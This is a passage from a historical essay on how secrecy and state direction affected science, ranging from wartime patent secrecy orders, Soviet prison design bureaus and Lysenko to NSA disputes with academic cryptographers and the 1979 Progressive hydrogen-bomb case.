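Secrecy orders also changed what people patented, and perhaps what they chose to invent. When the government made secret an additional 10% of a patent holder's wartime applications in a field, the holder's chance of patenting in that field in the late 1940s fell by about 2.7 percentage points. The effect was nearly as large in the late 1950s. Small patent holders and those without government contracts reacted most strongly. Some may have kept inventing and held the results as trade secrets, but Gross thinks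 they probably did less research, because large firms would have reacted more if patent holders had only switched to trade secrets.

At the chemical company Du Pont, secrecy seems to have kept products off the market. Gross searched its catalogues for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared, but in 1944 and 1946 almost none of those from secret patents did. The difference had disappeared by 1949.

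The orders apparently kept inventions out of public view. New words from the titles of secret patents were no more common than other new words in patents and books until 1945, when their use suddenly rose. This is good evidence that the public did not learn of the inventions, but it is weak evidence about foreign spies, who were unlikely to publish what they stole. It is also unclear how much American invention suffered overall, because the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war.

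### How scientists fared when contact broke down after 1914

The First World War allows a broader test, because it separated whole scientific communities. Journals from enemy countries arrived very late, international conferences stopped, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) combined worldwide lists of university scientists with the papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930, Nobel Prize nominations and 2.5 million US patents.

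After the First World War began in 1914, the share of citations that scientists on each side gave to the other's recent work, relative to work from home, fell by about 85%. Citations to the enemy's pre-war research did not fall in the same way, so ignorance of the new work is a more likely explanation than refusal to cite the enemy.

To estimate the harm, Iaria and his colleagues compared scientists who had relied on the best research from the other side with those who had relied on the best research from home. American biochemists, for example, had depended more on enemy research than American biologists had, and the results imply that their output fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. Scientists in fields that had relied on enemy research also produced fewer papers with new scientific terms and less work that led to a Nobel nomination.

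Scientists who had relied on the top 1% of papers lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3%. Scientists with above-average records also lost far more than the rest. A secrecy rule that covers only a few outstanding results could therefore do harm out of proportion to the number of papers it covers, particularly to the most able researchers outside the programme.

War disrupted research in many other ways, but the comparison allows for anything that affected all scientists equally, and the results held up without chemists, who did the most weapons work. Iaria and his colleagues also used some 6,500 obituaries to check that the scientists who lost access had not died in greater numbers. In 1914 both sides lost access to each other's work, but scientists in a modern secret laboratory can usually still read what outsiders publish, so most of the loss would fall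 on the outsiders.

### A discovery made twice

Outsiders may also spend years rediscovering what researchers in a secret laboratory already know. Until the 1970s, anyone who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, realized that this might be unnecessary. The recipient could publish one key for locking messages and keep the key for unlocking them private. Ellis did not have a practical way to do this, but his colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, soon found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

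In the United States, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and their own version of Williamson's method in 1976. A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT worked out the system now called RSA, of which Cocks's method was a special case.

A toy example shows how RSA works. The recipient picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33. She publishes 33 and a locking exponent, 3, and keeps an unlocking exponent, 7, to herself. To send her the number 4, someone raises it to the power of 3, which gives 64, and divides by 33. The remainder, 31, is the coded message. The recipient raises 31 to the power of 7, divides by 33, and gets a remainder of 4. An eavesdropper could work out the unlocking exponent by splitting 33 into 3 × 11, but nobody knows a practical way for ordinary computers to split the product of two primes with hundreds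 of digits each.

GCHQ made little practical use of the discovery, partly because the computers of the early 1970s were too slow. It did not publicly acknowledge the work until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. By then, people outside GCHQ had used the published methods to protect payments and messages on the internet, despite early opposition from the US National Security Agency. Academics had also spent 20 years trying to break the methods, and that scrutiny is the main reason to trust them.

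Secrecy delayed the public arrival of public-key cryptography by only three or four years, because Diffie and others discovered it independently. Without them, the delay could have been much longer. Ellis's colleagues got no public credit for their discovery during the years when they might have built careers on it. A laboratory that keeps a discovery secret usually cannot know how soon someone else will make it, and so cannot predict how much the secrecy will help security or harm everyone else.

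### The work of guarding secrets

Secrecy also takes up the time of the people who maintain it. In the Soviet Union, officials recorded every secret document from its creation until they archived or burned it. Mark Harrison's *Accounting for Secrets* (2013) likens this to a tax on government business that officials paid every time a document changed hands. The lists of secret documents were also secret, so officials had to record those too. Asif Siddiqi's *The materiality of secrets* describes a "parasitic bureaucracy" that grew up around secrecy, including special offices in workplaces and closed library collections for censored books.

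Harrison used a detailed catalogue of files from the KGB, the Soviet security service, in Lithuania to estimate the burden of secrecy. Between 1954 and 1982, about 34% of the management files in the archive dealt with handling secret paperwork. For comparison, Harrison (2015), in *Costing secrecy*, calculates that the US Departments of Defense, State and Justice spent the equivalent of 3.1% of the direct costs of their activities on protecting secrets in 2010.

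The two figures measure different things, one files and the other money. The KGB was also probably more secretive than most Soviet offices, and Harrison warns that applying its figure to the whole bureaucracy would require very speculative assumptions. But even a much smaller burden would take a good deal of time from other work.

Fear of punishment made the effects of secrecy worse. In 1947 Stalin introduced long prison sentences for carelessly revealing secrets, partly because he thought researchers were too willing to share their findings with the Soviet Union's former allies. The locations of labour camps were secret, so a camp commander who ordered food could not legally tell the supplier where to deliver it. Some of the rules were so secret that officials responsible for following them lacked the clearance to read them. Commanders found ways around the law, and officials in Moscow spent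 years discussing solutions that none of them dared to approve.

### When physicists chose secrecy

Nuclear physicists began keeping secrets before the government required it. Early in 1939, soon after the discovery of fission, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues in America and France not to publish results that could help Germany build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused, and in April it reported that fission released several neutrons, which made a chain reaction look possible. Two days later, the Hamburg chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German army about the possibility of nuclear explosives.

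Szilard had more success in 1940. He held back a paper of his own, and Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish a measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. Later that year, American physicists set up a committee to which journals sent sensitive papers before printing them. Authors could have their work published after the war with the original date, so they kept the credit. According to Mark and Scher's *Governing AI R&D* (2025), Fermi later pointed out that physicists, not generals or security officers, had started this secrecy.

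Fermi's measurement showed that pure graphite, a form of carbon, could slow neutrons in a reactor without absorbing too many of them. The Americans used graphite in the first reactor, in 1942, and later in the reactors that made plutonium. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured the absorption in 1941 and got a figure that was too high, probably because his graphite contained impurities. The German project turned to heavy water but never obtained enough of it. Mark and Scher quote Arvin Quist of the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, who sets out the standard view that German efforts might have gone very differently if the American result had been public.

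Mark Walker, the historian who disputed the physicists' story of resistance to Nazism, also doubts this account. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, suspected that impurities had spoiled Bothe's result and told the army. Walker thinks army officials understood that very pure graphite might work but thought it would cost too much, and expected to get heavy water from a plant in occupied Norway. If so, the missing American measurement was not decisive. Defenders of the standard view can reply that a firm published figure would have made the expense easier to justify than Hanle's suspicion did.

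Even with a working reactor, Germany would have needed an enormous industrial effort to make a bomb. In 1942 the army concluded that nuclear weapons would not come in time to affect the war and gave up control of the project. Withholding the graphite result may therefore have removed one of Germany's chances without changing the outcome. It was still a sensible precaution, because Szilard could not have known in 1940 how little Germany would invest. It also did comparatively little harm to science, because the physicists withheld a limited number of papers, experts in the field chose which ones, and the people who needed the results for the American project could still read them.

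Wartime secrecy could not hide the discovery of fission, which was already in print. In an interview kept by Voices of the Manhattan Project, one recruit recalled guessing what the secret work was after an evening reading chemistry journals. The halt in publication was also a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge him to start a Soviet project.

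## Direction: what happens when the state chooses the problems

Stalin started a bomb project, which gave Soviet physicists a problem the state had chosen. A government can direct research by paying scientists to work on a problem, by ordering them to work on it, or by dictating which answer is correct. A scientist who takes a government contract can usually turn down the next one, but a prisoner cannot refuse an assignment, and a geneticist whose government denies that genes exist cannot do genetics at all.

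### Paying: the wartime research office

Before the Second World War the US government paid for very little research outside agriculture. Many academics preferred this because they feared public money would restrict their freedom. In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution of Washington, persuaded President Roosevelt to fund civilian research on weapons. A year later Roosevelt put this work under a new Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), with Bush in charge. Bush mostly left scientists at their universities and companies and paid for the work by contract, whereas in the First World War the government had pulled them out of their laboratories.

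Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, counted 2,254 of these contracts with 461 contractors, worth more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars. OSRD set its priorities together with the armed forces, and a project had to help win the current war, so the atomic bomb came ahead of advanced rockets. A contract typically specified the problem and a due date for the final report but left the methods to the researchers. Accepting a contract was voluntary, although young men doing war research could often avoid the draft.

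OSRD's researchers developed radar, new treatments for malaria and ways to mass-produce penicillin, and began work on the atomic bomb. At the height of the war, the government paid for the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

Gross and Sampat studied how long the effects lasted. They grouped American patents into clusters by county and field of technology, then calculated what share of each cluster's patents from 1941 to 1948 came from OSRD-funded work. In communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT's radar laboratory, the share was nearly half. Before 1940, the clusters that later received a lot of OSRD money had been growing no faster than the others. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50% more patents per year than the unfunded ones. Communications patents in Middlesex rose almost thirtyfold during the war, fell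 back to their old level, and by 1965 had climbed to over ten times that level.

The clusters grew mainly because firms other than OSRD's contractors moved in or started up there, and patents that built directly on OSRD inventions do not account for the growth. This suggests that the wartime work had left behind skilled people and useful connections.

OSRD may have picked fields that were about to grow quickly anyway, though Gross and Sampat reply that it chose them for short-term military need. They also found that, after the war, American patenting in the most heavily funded fields grew over 50% more than British and French patenting in the same fields, even allowing for slower growth in those countries overall. But the study is better evidence for spending heavily on research than for letting the state pick the topics, because nobody knows what the same scientists would have invented with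 the same money and a free choice of problems. Gross and Sampat's *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* also cautions against generalizing from the war to other settings.

### Bush against Kilgore

Toward the end of the war, most people in Washington agreed that the government should keep funding university research but disagreed about who should direct it. Harley Kilgore, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, wanted elected politicians to have a large say. In 1944 he proposed a National Science Foundation that would fund research on particular social and economic problems, spread the money around the country, and keep the resulting patents publicly owned. The Wilson Quarterly's *Changed Partnership* calls this a "social welfare" approach. Kilgore disliked OSRD because it had given so much to big companies and a few universities, and had let many of them keep the patents.

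Bush answered in 1945 with *Science, The Endless Frontier*, a report to the president that proposed a foundation run by scientists to support basic research by the best people, wherever they were. Although he had just managed the largest programme of directed research in American history, Bush thought that OSRD had drawn on a stock of basic knowledge that now needed replenishing. On that point he was close to Polanyi, who thought that nobody could plan discoveries by their uses.

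President Truman vetoed a version of Bush's foundation in 1947 because its director would not have answered to him. When Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950, scientists ran most of it and it concentrated on basic research, as Bush had wished, but it had little money. By then the Navy, the Atomic Energy Commission and the National Institutes of Health had taken over many of OSRD's remaining contracts. These agencies had their own missions, and they directed most of the research, rather than scientists, as Bush had wanted, or voters, as Kilgore had wanted.

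The later evidence partly supports both men. Federal research brought lasting economic benefits, as Bush predicted, although the research Gross and Sampat studied was mostly applied. They also think Kilgore was right to worry about concentration, because the places that benefited from the war kept their lead for decades.

### Did military money distort American physics?

The military became the main funder of academic physics. It supplied 96% of the field's research money in 1949 and 98% in 1954, according to figures from the historian Paul Forman cited in Kaiser's *Cold War Classroom* (2020).

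Forman (1987), in *Behind Quantum Electronics*, argued that military funding had changed the character of physics. American physicists believed they were using the generals to pay for research they would have wanted to do anyway, but Forman thought the generals had benefited more. In his view, physicists had turned away from understanding nature toward controlling it with ever more skill, and continued to call the result fundamental.

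His main evidence came from quantum electronics, the use of energy changes inside atoms and molecules to produce or strengthen radio waves and light. In 1954 Charles Townes and his colleagues at Columbia University built the first maser, the forerunner of the laser. They collected ammonia molecules carrying extra energy. A microwave passing through made the molecules release that energy in step with it, which strengthened the wave. The armed forces paid for Townes's laboratory, hoping for better radar receivers and more accurate clocks. Townes had thought of the device in 1951 while in Washington for a Navy committee on very short radio waves. The Office of Naval Research helped define the field as well as fund it. It later asked Townes to organize a conference on the technological uses of such effects, held in 1959, and the title included the words "Quantum Electronics," as Physics Today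 recounts.

Daniel Kevles, a historian of American physics, replied in 1990 that calling physics distorted implies an undistorted physics to compare it with, which has never existed. Physicists have always taken problems from industry, war and the instruments available to them. He also pointed out that military agencies paid for much research with no obvious use, including work on nuclei and elementary particles, and that many physicists sincerely believed in defending their country.

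Kevles is right that the funding figures can't settle the question by themselves, because too few American physicists worked without military money to form a comparison group. Soviet physicists provide a rough one. Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov developed the maser independently in Moscow and shared the 1964 Nobel Prize with Townes. Scientists in both countries were evidently ready for the idea, but both governments were also interested in radar.

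A narrower version of Forman's claim, that physicists who built devices neglected deeper questions, can be tested. *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) uses the papers of physicists in Forman's chosen field and finds that the same people worked on military devices and fundamental problems at the same time. That counts against the strong version of his thesis. It is weaker evidence about physicists whose interests had no military use, some of whom may have changed subject or never got a post. It seems fair to conclude that the money moved American physicists toward electronics, but not that it made them worse physicists.

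### Ordering: the Soviet prison laboratories

In October 1937 the Soviet secret police arrested Andrei Tupolev, the country's leading aircraft designer, on invented charges of sabotage and espionage, according to Vintage Aviation News' *Today in Aviation History*. About a year later, they moved him from an ordinary prison to a new prison design bureau near Moscow, where many of his colleagues were also prisoners. The bureau had a barracks, a kitchen and a workroom with desks, according to VVS Air War's *Aviation design in the Gulag and the development of the Tu-2* (2016).

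Russians called a prison design bureau a *sharashka*. Its prisoners had decent food, warm quarters and interesting work, while other prisoners were dying in the labour camps. They also hoped to be freed if a design succeeded. The Tu-2, a bomber that Tupolev designed as a prisoner, first flew in January 1941. Another imprisoned designer, Vladimir Petlyakov, produced the Pe-2 bomber, of which Soviet factories built more than 11,000. Lateral Magazine's *Science in the Sharashki* mentions a secret police report that listed 20 completed weapons projects, 12 of them in mass production. The police were reporting on their own success and had good reason to leave out the failures, but the two bombers were very good aircraft.

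Researchers working under coercion could still produce original work. The inventor Leon Theremin, working as a prisoner, designed a listening device that needed no battery. In 1945, Soviet schoolchildren gave the American ambassador a carved wooden seal with the device hidden inside, and it went undetected in his residence for seven years.

Still, it is hard to credit the prisons with these results. Designers who were never imprisoned did at least as well. Sergei Ilyushin's free bureau designed the Il-2 attack aircraft, of which the Soviet Union built more than 36,000. Tupolev already knew how to design bombers when the police arrested him, and he lost at least a year of work because of the arrest. The police also shot Georgy Langemak, one of the country's best rocket engineers, in 1938. They sent Sergei Korolev, who later led the team that launched Sputnik, to a gold mine in the Far East,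 where he nearly died before they transferred him to Tupolev's bureau.

The secret police seem to have overlooked these costs because the labour appeared to be free. They even arrested people for their skills. *From Bounded to Juxtapositional* (David-Fox, 2016) summarizes research by Asif Siddiqi showing that the police targeted geologists, for example, because the camps' mines needed them. Working in a useful profession therefore put people in more danger, which gave others a reason to avoid it.

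Prisoners mostly worked to a specification, such as a bomber with a given speed and load. They could not easily drop it to follow up a surprising result, nor could they easily publish their findings or argue with colleagues abroad. A man already convicted of sabotage also had good reason to avoid a risky design. The geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky, who studied the biological effects of radiation as a prisoner in the Urals, was among the exceptions. But the sharashki are remembered for aircraft, engines and spying equipment, and hardly at all for discoveries.

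Refusing to work on the Soviet bomb was dangerous even for the most famous physicists, though most of the leading physicists on the project were not prisoners. In late 1945 Pyotr Kapitsa complained to Stalin about Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who ran the project. He compared Beria to a conductor who waves his baton but can't read the score, and asked to leave the project. Stalin spared his life, but Kapitsa lost his institute and spent the following years doing experiments at his country house.

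### Dictating the answers: Lysenko

Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family, became known in the late 1920s for *vernalization*, which meant soaking and chilling winter wheat seeds so that farmers could sow them in spring. The effect is real, and others had noticed it before him, but Lysenko claimed that it greatly increased harvests, and later that plants could pass such changes on to their offspring. Geneticists objected that heredity depends on genes, which the treatment does not change in the way he supposed, and Lysenko came to deny that genes existed.

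Lysenko offered quick results when the government was desperate for them. Stalin's seizure of peasant farms had wrecked agriculture, and in 1931 the government told plant breeders to produce new varieties in about four years instead of ten or more. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, thought this unrealistic, but Lysenko promised to do it in less than three. He tested his methods by sending questionnaires to collective farms, which often had no proper untreated plots for comparison. The managers who filled in the questionnaires had good reason to report success.

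Vavilov encouraged Lysenko at first but turned against him as Lysenko's claims grew. In 1938 Lysenko became president of the Soviet agricultural academy. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died of starvation in prison in 1943.

Geneticists continued to argue with Lysenko after the war, and by early 1948 they seemed to be winning. Even the head of the Communist Party's science department criticized him in a lecture. Lysenko appealed to Stalin, who took his side and personally edited the speech Lysenko gave at the academy's session, which opened on 31 July and lasted a week. Several geneticists spoke against Lysenko, apparently believing that the question was still open. On the last day Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee had read and approved his report, and three of his opponents promptly recanted.

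Officials then closed genetics laboratories, destroyed stocks of experimental flies, rewrote textbooks and dismissed geneticists. Writers often say that about 3,000 biologists lost their jobs, though the figure is hard to verify. For about the next 16 years, most Soviet biology students learned that genetics was a false science. Meanwhile, biologists elsewhere worked out the structure of DNA and began to decipher the genetic code.

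The harm to farming is harder to measure, because Soviet agriculture would have done badly even without Lysenko. Collective farmers had little reason to work hard, and the state invested too little in fertilizer and machinery. The damage to biology is much clearer. The Soviet Union had been among the leaders in genetics in the 1920s, and it later had to train a new generation of geneticists almost from the beginning.

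Lysenko fell only after the party removed his protector, Nikita Khrushchev, in 1964. Inspectors then visited Lysenko's experimental farm and found that he had misrepresented his results. MIT Technology Review's *Peering In at Soviet Science* summarizes the historian Loren Graham's argument that Lysenko was eventually defeated by the facts, since Western farmers got better harvests and Western biologists had overwhelming evidence for genes. That evidence was necessary, but it had been strong for many years before 1964. Until Lysenko fell, a few geneticists had kept working under the protection of physicists, in institutes where he had no authority.

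### Why Stalin spared physics

Soviet physics came under similar attack. Some philosophers and less successful physicists called relativity and quantum mechanics "idealist," meaning contrary to Marxist materialism. The authorities planned a conference for March 1949 that would probably have condemned both theories, but cancelled it at the last moment.

According to a well-known story, Beria asked Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb project, whether the theories really had to be abandoned. Kurchatov replied that the bomb would then have to be abandoned too. Stalin supposedly told Beria to leave the physicists in peace, adding, "We can always shoot them later." The story comes from later recollections, so the conversation may not have happened in that form, but the reasoning is plausible. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that August.

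As in Germany, a weapon based on bad physics would soon have failed visibly. But a new wheat variety takes years to develop, and any failure can be blamed on bad weather or lazy peasants. Kurchatov also controlled something that Stalin badly wanted, while Vavilov could only say that improvement would be slow. Ideology mattered less than one might expect. When Lysenko claimed in a draft speech that every science serves a social class, Stalin wrote a mocking question about mathematics in the margin.

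### Graham's case that money matters more than freedom

Holloway (2017) warns that a lecture on science and totalitarianism might dwell on Lysenko when there is much more to discuss. By the late 1980s, the Soviet Union had the largest scientific community in the world. Physics Today's *Freedom and physics* (2014) counts eight Nobel laureates in physics who were educated and did their prize-winning work there. Soviet mathematicians were among the best anywhere.

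In *What Have We Learned About Science and Technology from the Russian Experience?*, Graham uses this record to challenge the common Western belief that science can flourish only in free societies. In his view, the Soviet state persecuted scientists atrociously but also gave them more money, relative to its resources, than any other country ever had. He concludes that "the support counted for more than the repression."

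Feinberg (1992), in *Soviet Science in Danger*, made a similar case from experience. He had worked as a physicist in Moscow under Stalin and did not play down the terror, but he called the state's support for science "a helping hand, albeit a stern and bloody one." He recalled that after the German invasion Stalin exempted scientists, including historians and philologists, from military service and gave them the same food ration as factory workers. New institutes with good equipment opened even during the worst persecution.

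The collapse of the Soviet Union came close to testing Graham's argument, because scientists gained freedom and lost their funding at the same time. Feinberg calculated that by January 1992 a typical scientist's salary bought roughly as much food as $60 to $130 a month would buy in America, and the director of a large institute earned less than a bus driver. Many of the best researchers left the country. Graham (2002), in *Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support*, reports that many people feared Russian science might die.

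This is strong evidence that science needs money, but weaker evidence that it can do without freedom. The whole economy was collapsing, and a physicist who moved from Moscow to Princeton was a loss to Russia but not necessarily to physics. Soviet results also look less impressive given how many scientists the country had. Pendlebury found in *Physics Stands Out As Foremost Field In Soviet Science* that Soviet researchers complained most about a lack of equipment and computers, so even generous spending did not always reach the laboratory. The physicist Andre Geim, who trained in Moscow in the 1980s, recalled that the surest way for an experimenter to become famous was to confirm an eminent Soviet theorist's theory.

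Graham's evidence also concerns political liberty, which is different from professional autonomy. Soviet physicists could not criticize the party, but they mostly judged one another by the ordinary standards of physics. Where scientists lost that power, as in biology, the science declined even with state support. *Science in the New Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that the Soviet system worked poorly in fields run by second-rate scientists.

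Repression may have helped physics in one respect. Feinberg remembered that talented young people chose fundamental science because it required fewer lies than other careers. A democracy could not copy this advantage, because it depended on making journalism, law and history worse. It also could not copy Stalin's budget, which Feinberg says came from taking almost everything the peasants produced.

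### Polanyi's prediction

Polanyi's reasoning suggests that state direction should work best when people know what they want and already understand the science they need, a more modest prediction than his claim that nobody can shape science. The cases so far fit this prediction fairly well. OSRD's work on penicillin allows a closer comparison because the government pursued the same drug by two methods at once.

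| Programme | Knowledge at the start | Who judged the results | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| American radar | Good: Britain shared a powerful working transmitter tube in 1940 | Engineers and the armed forces | Great success |
| Penicillin from mould | Fair: the mould already produced the drug in small amounts | Chemists, doctors and drug companies | Mass production by 1944 |
| Penicillin by chemical synthesis | Poor: chemists disagreed about the molecule's structure | Chemists | No practical method during the war |
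| Aircraft from the sharashki | Good: the designers were already experts | Test pilots and the air force | Successful aircraft, at a terrible human cost |
| Lysenko's crops | Poor: breeders could not deliver what the state demanded | Lysenko and the party | Failure that lasted for decades |

The chemists who tried to synthesize penicillin had the same goal as their colleagues who grew mould, and they had money, talent and the urgency of war. They lacked basic knowledge that more state direction could not supply. Their failure did little harm because they admitted that the method did not work, and the government relied on the mould. Lysenko also faced a hard problem with an urgent deadline, but he could have his critics removed, so the state kept funding methods that did not work.

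The discovery of nuclear fission supports Polanyi's argument about the limits of planning. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered it in Berlin in 1938 while looking for elements heavier than uranium. No government could sensibly have ordered an atomic bomb in 1937, but by 1942 physicists understood enough for one to do so.

But Polanyi was wrong that a state cannot shape science at all. If Forman is even partly right, military money shaped American physics for decades, and the results included the maser. In December 1945 Edward Purcell, who had spent the war working on radar at MIT, used similar radio techniques to detect signals from atomic nuclei in a block of paraffin wax. Hospital MRI scanners now depend on that effect. Purcell had developed his skills through directed research, but nobody had assigned him the experiment. He and two friends did it in their spare time with a magnet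 borrowed from Harvard.

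## Where the line between open and classified research was drawn

Edward Purcell used techniques he had learned on secret radar work in a spare-time experiment, which he published in an ordinary physics journal. Many American scientists moved between secret and open research in this way, and for decades the government had no general rule about which results it could keep out of print. It adopted one in 1985, a few years after a dispute with a small group of academic cryptographers.

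### The warning letter of 1977

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that publishes journals and runs conferences. He warned that the IEEE and its authors might be breaking arms-export law by publishing papers on cryptography. Martin Hellman, who had published the idea of public-key cryptography with Whitfield Diffie in 1976, was about to present new work at an IEEE symposium with two Stanford students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig.

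Reporters soon discovered that Meyer worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. The Senate Intelligence Committee looked into claims that the NSA was harassing researchers, and the agency's director, Bobby Inman, cited the committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own. But Hellman had reason to be nervous because, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), he had earlier asked the NSA which topics to avoid, and its staff would not tell him.

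Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, concluded that Hellman could legally publish. Neither the executive order on classified information nor the Atomic Energy Act covered his work. Export law might cover it if a court treated a conference talk as an export, but the First Amendment might well defeat a prosecution on those grounds. Schwartz said Stanford would defend Hellman but could not go to jail for him. He advised against letting the students, Merkle and Pohlig, speak, partly because the university might struggle to justify paying their legal bills. Both wanted to speak anyway, but changed their minds after talking to their families, and stood on stage while Hellman presented their papers. The government took no action.

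In 1978 the patent office ordered George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, to keep his encryption device secret or risk two years in prison. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, notes that the office gave no reason or end date for the order and did not explain how to appeal it. The office withdrew the order within months, after protests and press coverage.

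### From compulsory control to voluntary review

Inman first wanted a law like the Atomic Energy Act to restrict cryptographic research, but neither Congress nor the Carter administration wanted one. The NSA also had some influence over grants, because from 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF) sent it cryptography proposals for comment, though the NSF made the final decision.

Reading proposals was a poor way to spot dangerous research. The NSA had approved the grant that Ron Rivest later used to develop RSA, because his proposal was so general that the agency's reviewers did not foresee where it might lead. In 1980 Inman told the NSF that publishing the results of new projects by Rivest and Leonard Adleman would seriously harm national security. The NSF funded both men anyway. Adleman's grant required him to withhold for up to 60 days any result that might need classifying, while officials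 reviewed it. MIT, where Rivest worked, objected to the same clause and negotiated different wording.

That year the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a nine-member group to find a compromise. The group considered making researchers submit every cryptography paper to the NSA before publication, but rejected this partly because its members, who had no clearances, could not judge how much secrecy the NSA needed. They also thought researchers would be more likely to cooperate with a voluntary system.

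Under the system the group recommended, authors could send a paper to the NSA at the same time as they sent it to a journal. The agency could ask for changes or a delay and would explain why as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to comply. Davida, a member of the group, voted against even this voluntary system because he feared it would lead to a compulsory one.

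By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and it settled both cases with the authors. It still worried that one "blockbuster" paper might slip through. The review system lasted about a decade, then broke down as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

Inman later said that foreign governments had adopted strong encryption more slowly than he had feared, so the damage to eavesdropping was smaller than he had expected. This is his recollection, which outsiders cannot check against the NSA's files. By 2014 he agreed with much of Hellman's view. He said that if he were deciding again, he would ask how quickly the academics could get their systems into use, because foreign spies had stolen F-35 fighter designs from poorly protected computers. Hellman thought he had been right about the need for public cryptography but had decided to fight out of ego.

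The NSA also used quieter methods to limit public cryptography. In the 1970s it had persuaded IBM to accept a 56-bit key instead of a 64-bit key for the national encryption standard. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so removing eight bits cut the number an attacker would have to try by a factor of 2⁸, or 256.

### The Corson report and Directive 189

Officials in the early 1980s worried about more than codes, because the Soviet Union was acquiring many kinds of American technology. The Defense Department and the NSF sponsored a National Academy of Sciences panel on the problem, chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. Its 1982 report concluded that the Soviets had obtained a good deal of technology, but little of it through universities and open scientific communication. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information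 Society* (1996), the panel thought that "security through secrecy" would discourage research and ultimately weaken American security.

The Corson panel wanted most university research to be free of restrictions and a small part to be classified. Between them it left a narrow grey area, where a contract could impose lighter limits such as advance review of papers. Research belonged there only if it met all four of these conditions:

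1. The field was moving quickly from basic science to application.
2. The work had direct military uses, or involved production techniques with both civilian and military uses.
3. The Soviet Union would gain a significant military benefit in the near term.
4. The United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally good controls.

President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), set no intermediate category between open and classified research. It states that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible." It defines fundamental research as basic or applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as opposed to proprietary research and industrial development. If security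 requires control of federally funded research at universities and laboratories, the government is to classify it. An agency must decide whether to classify a project before it awards the money, and must review its grants periodically.

The rule lets a scientist find out before she starts whether her work is secret, although a later review could change that. It also makes secrecy expensive for the government, because an agency that classifies a project must clear the staff and protect the files. The agency can't just require a professor to be discreet as a condition of her grant.

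The directive makes an exception for restrictions "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes," which include export law. It does not mention export controls, although COGR (2001), an association of research universities, described it as excluding university research from them. That protection comes mainly from exemptions in the export regulations. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned soon after the directive appeared that it contained a loophole.

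Directive 189 appears to still be in force in 2026, but because it is a presidential policy, a president could withdraw it without Congress's approval. The Defense Department has reaffirmed the directive for the fundamental research it funds, in a memorandum published by AAU, another university association. Newer research-security rules mostly restrict people and partnerships rather than publications. Since a presidential memorandum of January 2021, for example, agencies have required the researchers they support to disclose more about their foreign jobs and funding. A scientist may therefore lose a grant because of a collaboration even if she is free to publish its results.

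Computer scientists no longer take the directive for granted. In *Reclaiming the Future*, Aiken, Jensen and colleagues (2025) asked Congress and the president to reaffirm it and warned against creating a label such as "sensitive but not classified." Such a label would bring back something like Corson's grey area, possibly without his four conditions.

### The hydrogen bomb article

Directive 189 covers research the government pays for. In 1979, six years before the directive, the government tried to stop a private citizen from publishing his own account of how a hydrogen bomb is built. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with an economics degree and a few undergraduate science courses, had spent six months working it out by reading public sources, touring weapons plants and interviewing staff with official permission. *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine, planned to print the result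 to show how little nuclear secrecy achieved.

The Energy Department asked a federal court to block the article, arguing that the information was "born secret." The government claimed only that publication might help other countries get hydrogen bombs sooner, not that it would cause an immediate disaster. Judge Robert Warren granted the order, reasoning that wrongly ruling for the magazine could lead to nuclear war, after which nobody would have any rights to protect.

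Morland and his editors refused security clearances because they would have had to promise not to discuss the subject of their own article. Their lawyers accepted clearances and so could not tell their clients what the government had said in the closed hearing.

The case also gave away information. Scientists at the Argonne National Laboratory complained that the government's court papers had in effect confirmed that Morland's design was right, which nobody could have learned from public sources. A researcher for the defence found a detailed weapons report that officials had mistakenly put on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, describing a similar design. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November, after the order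 had delayed it for about six months.

### The influenza papers

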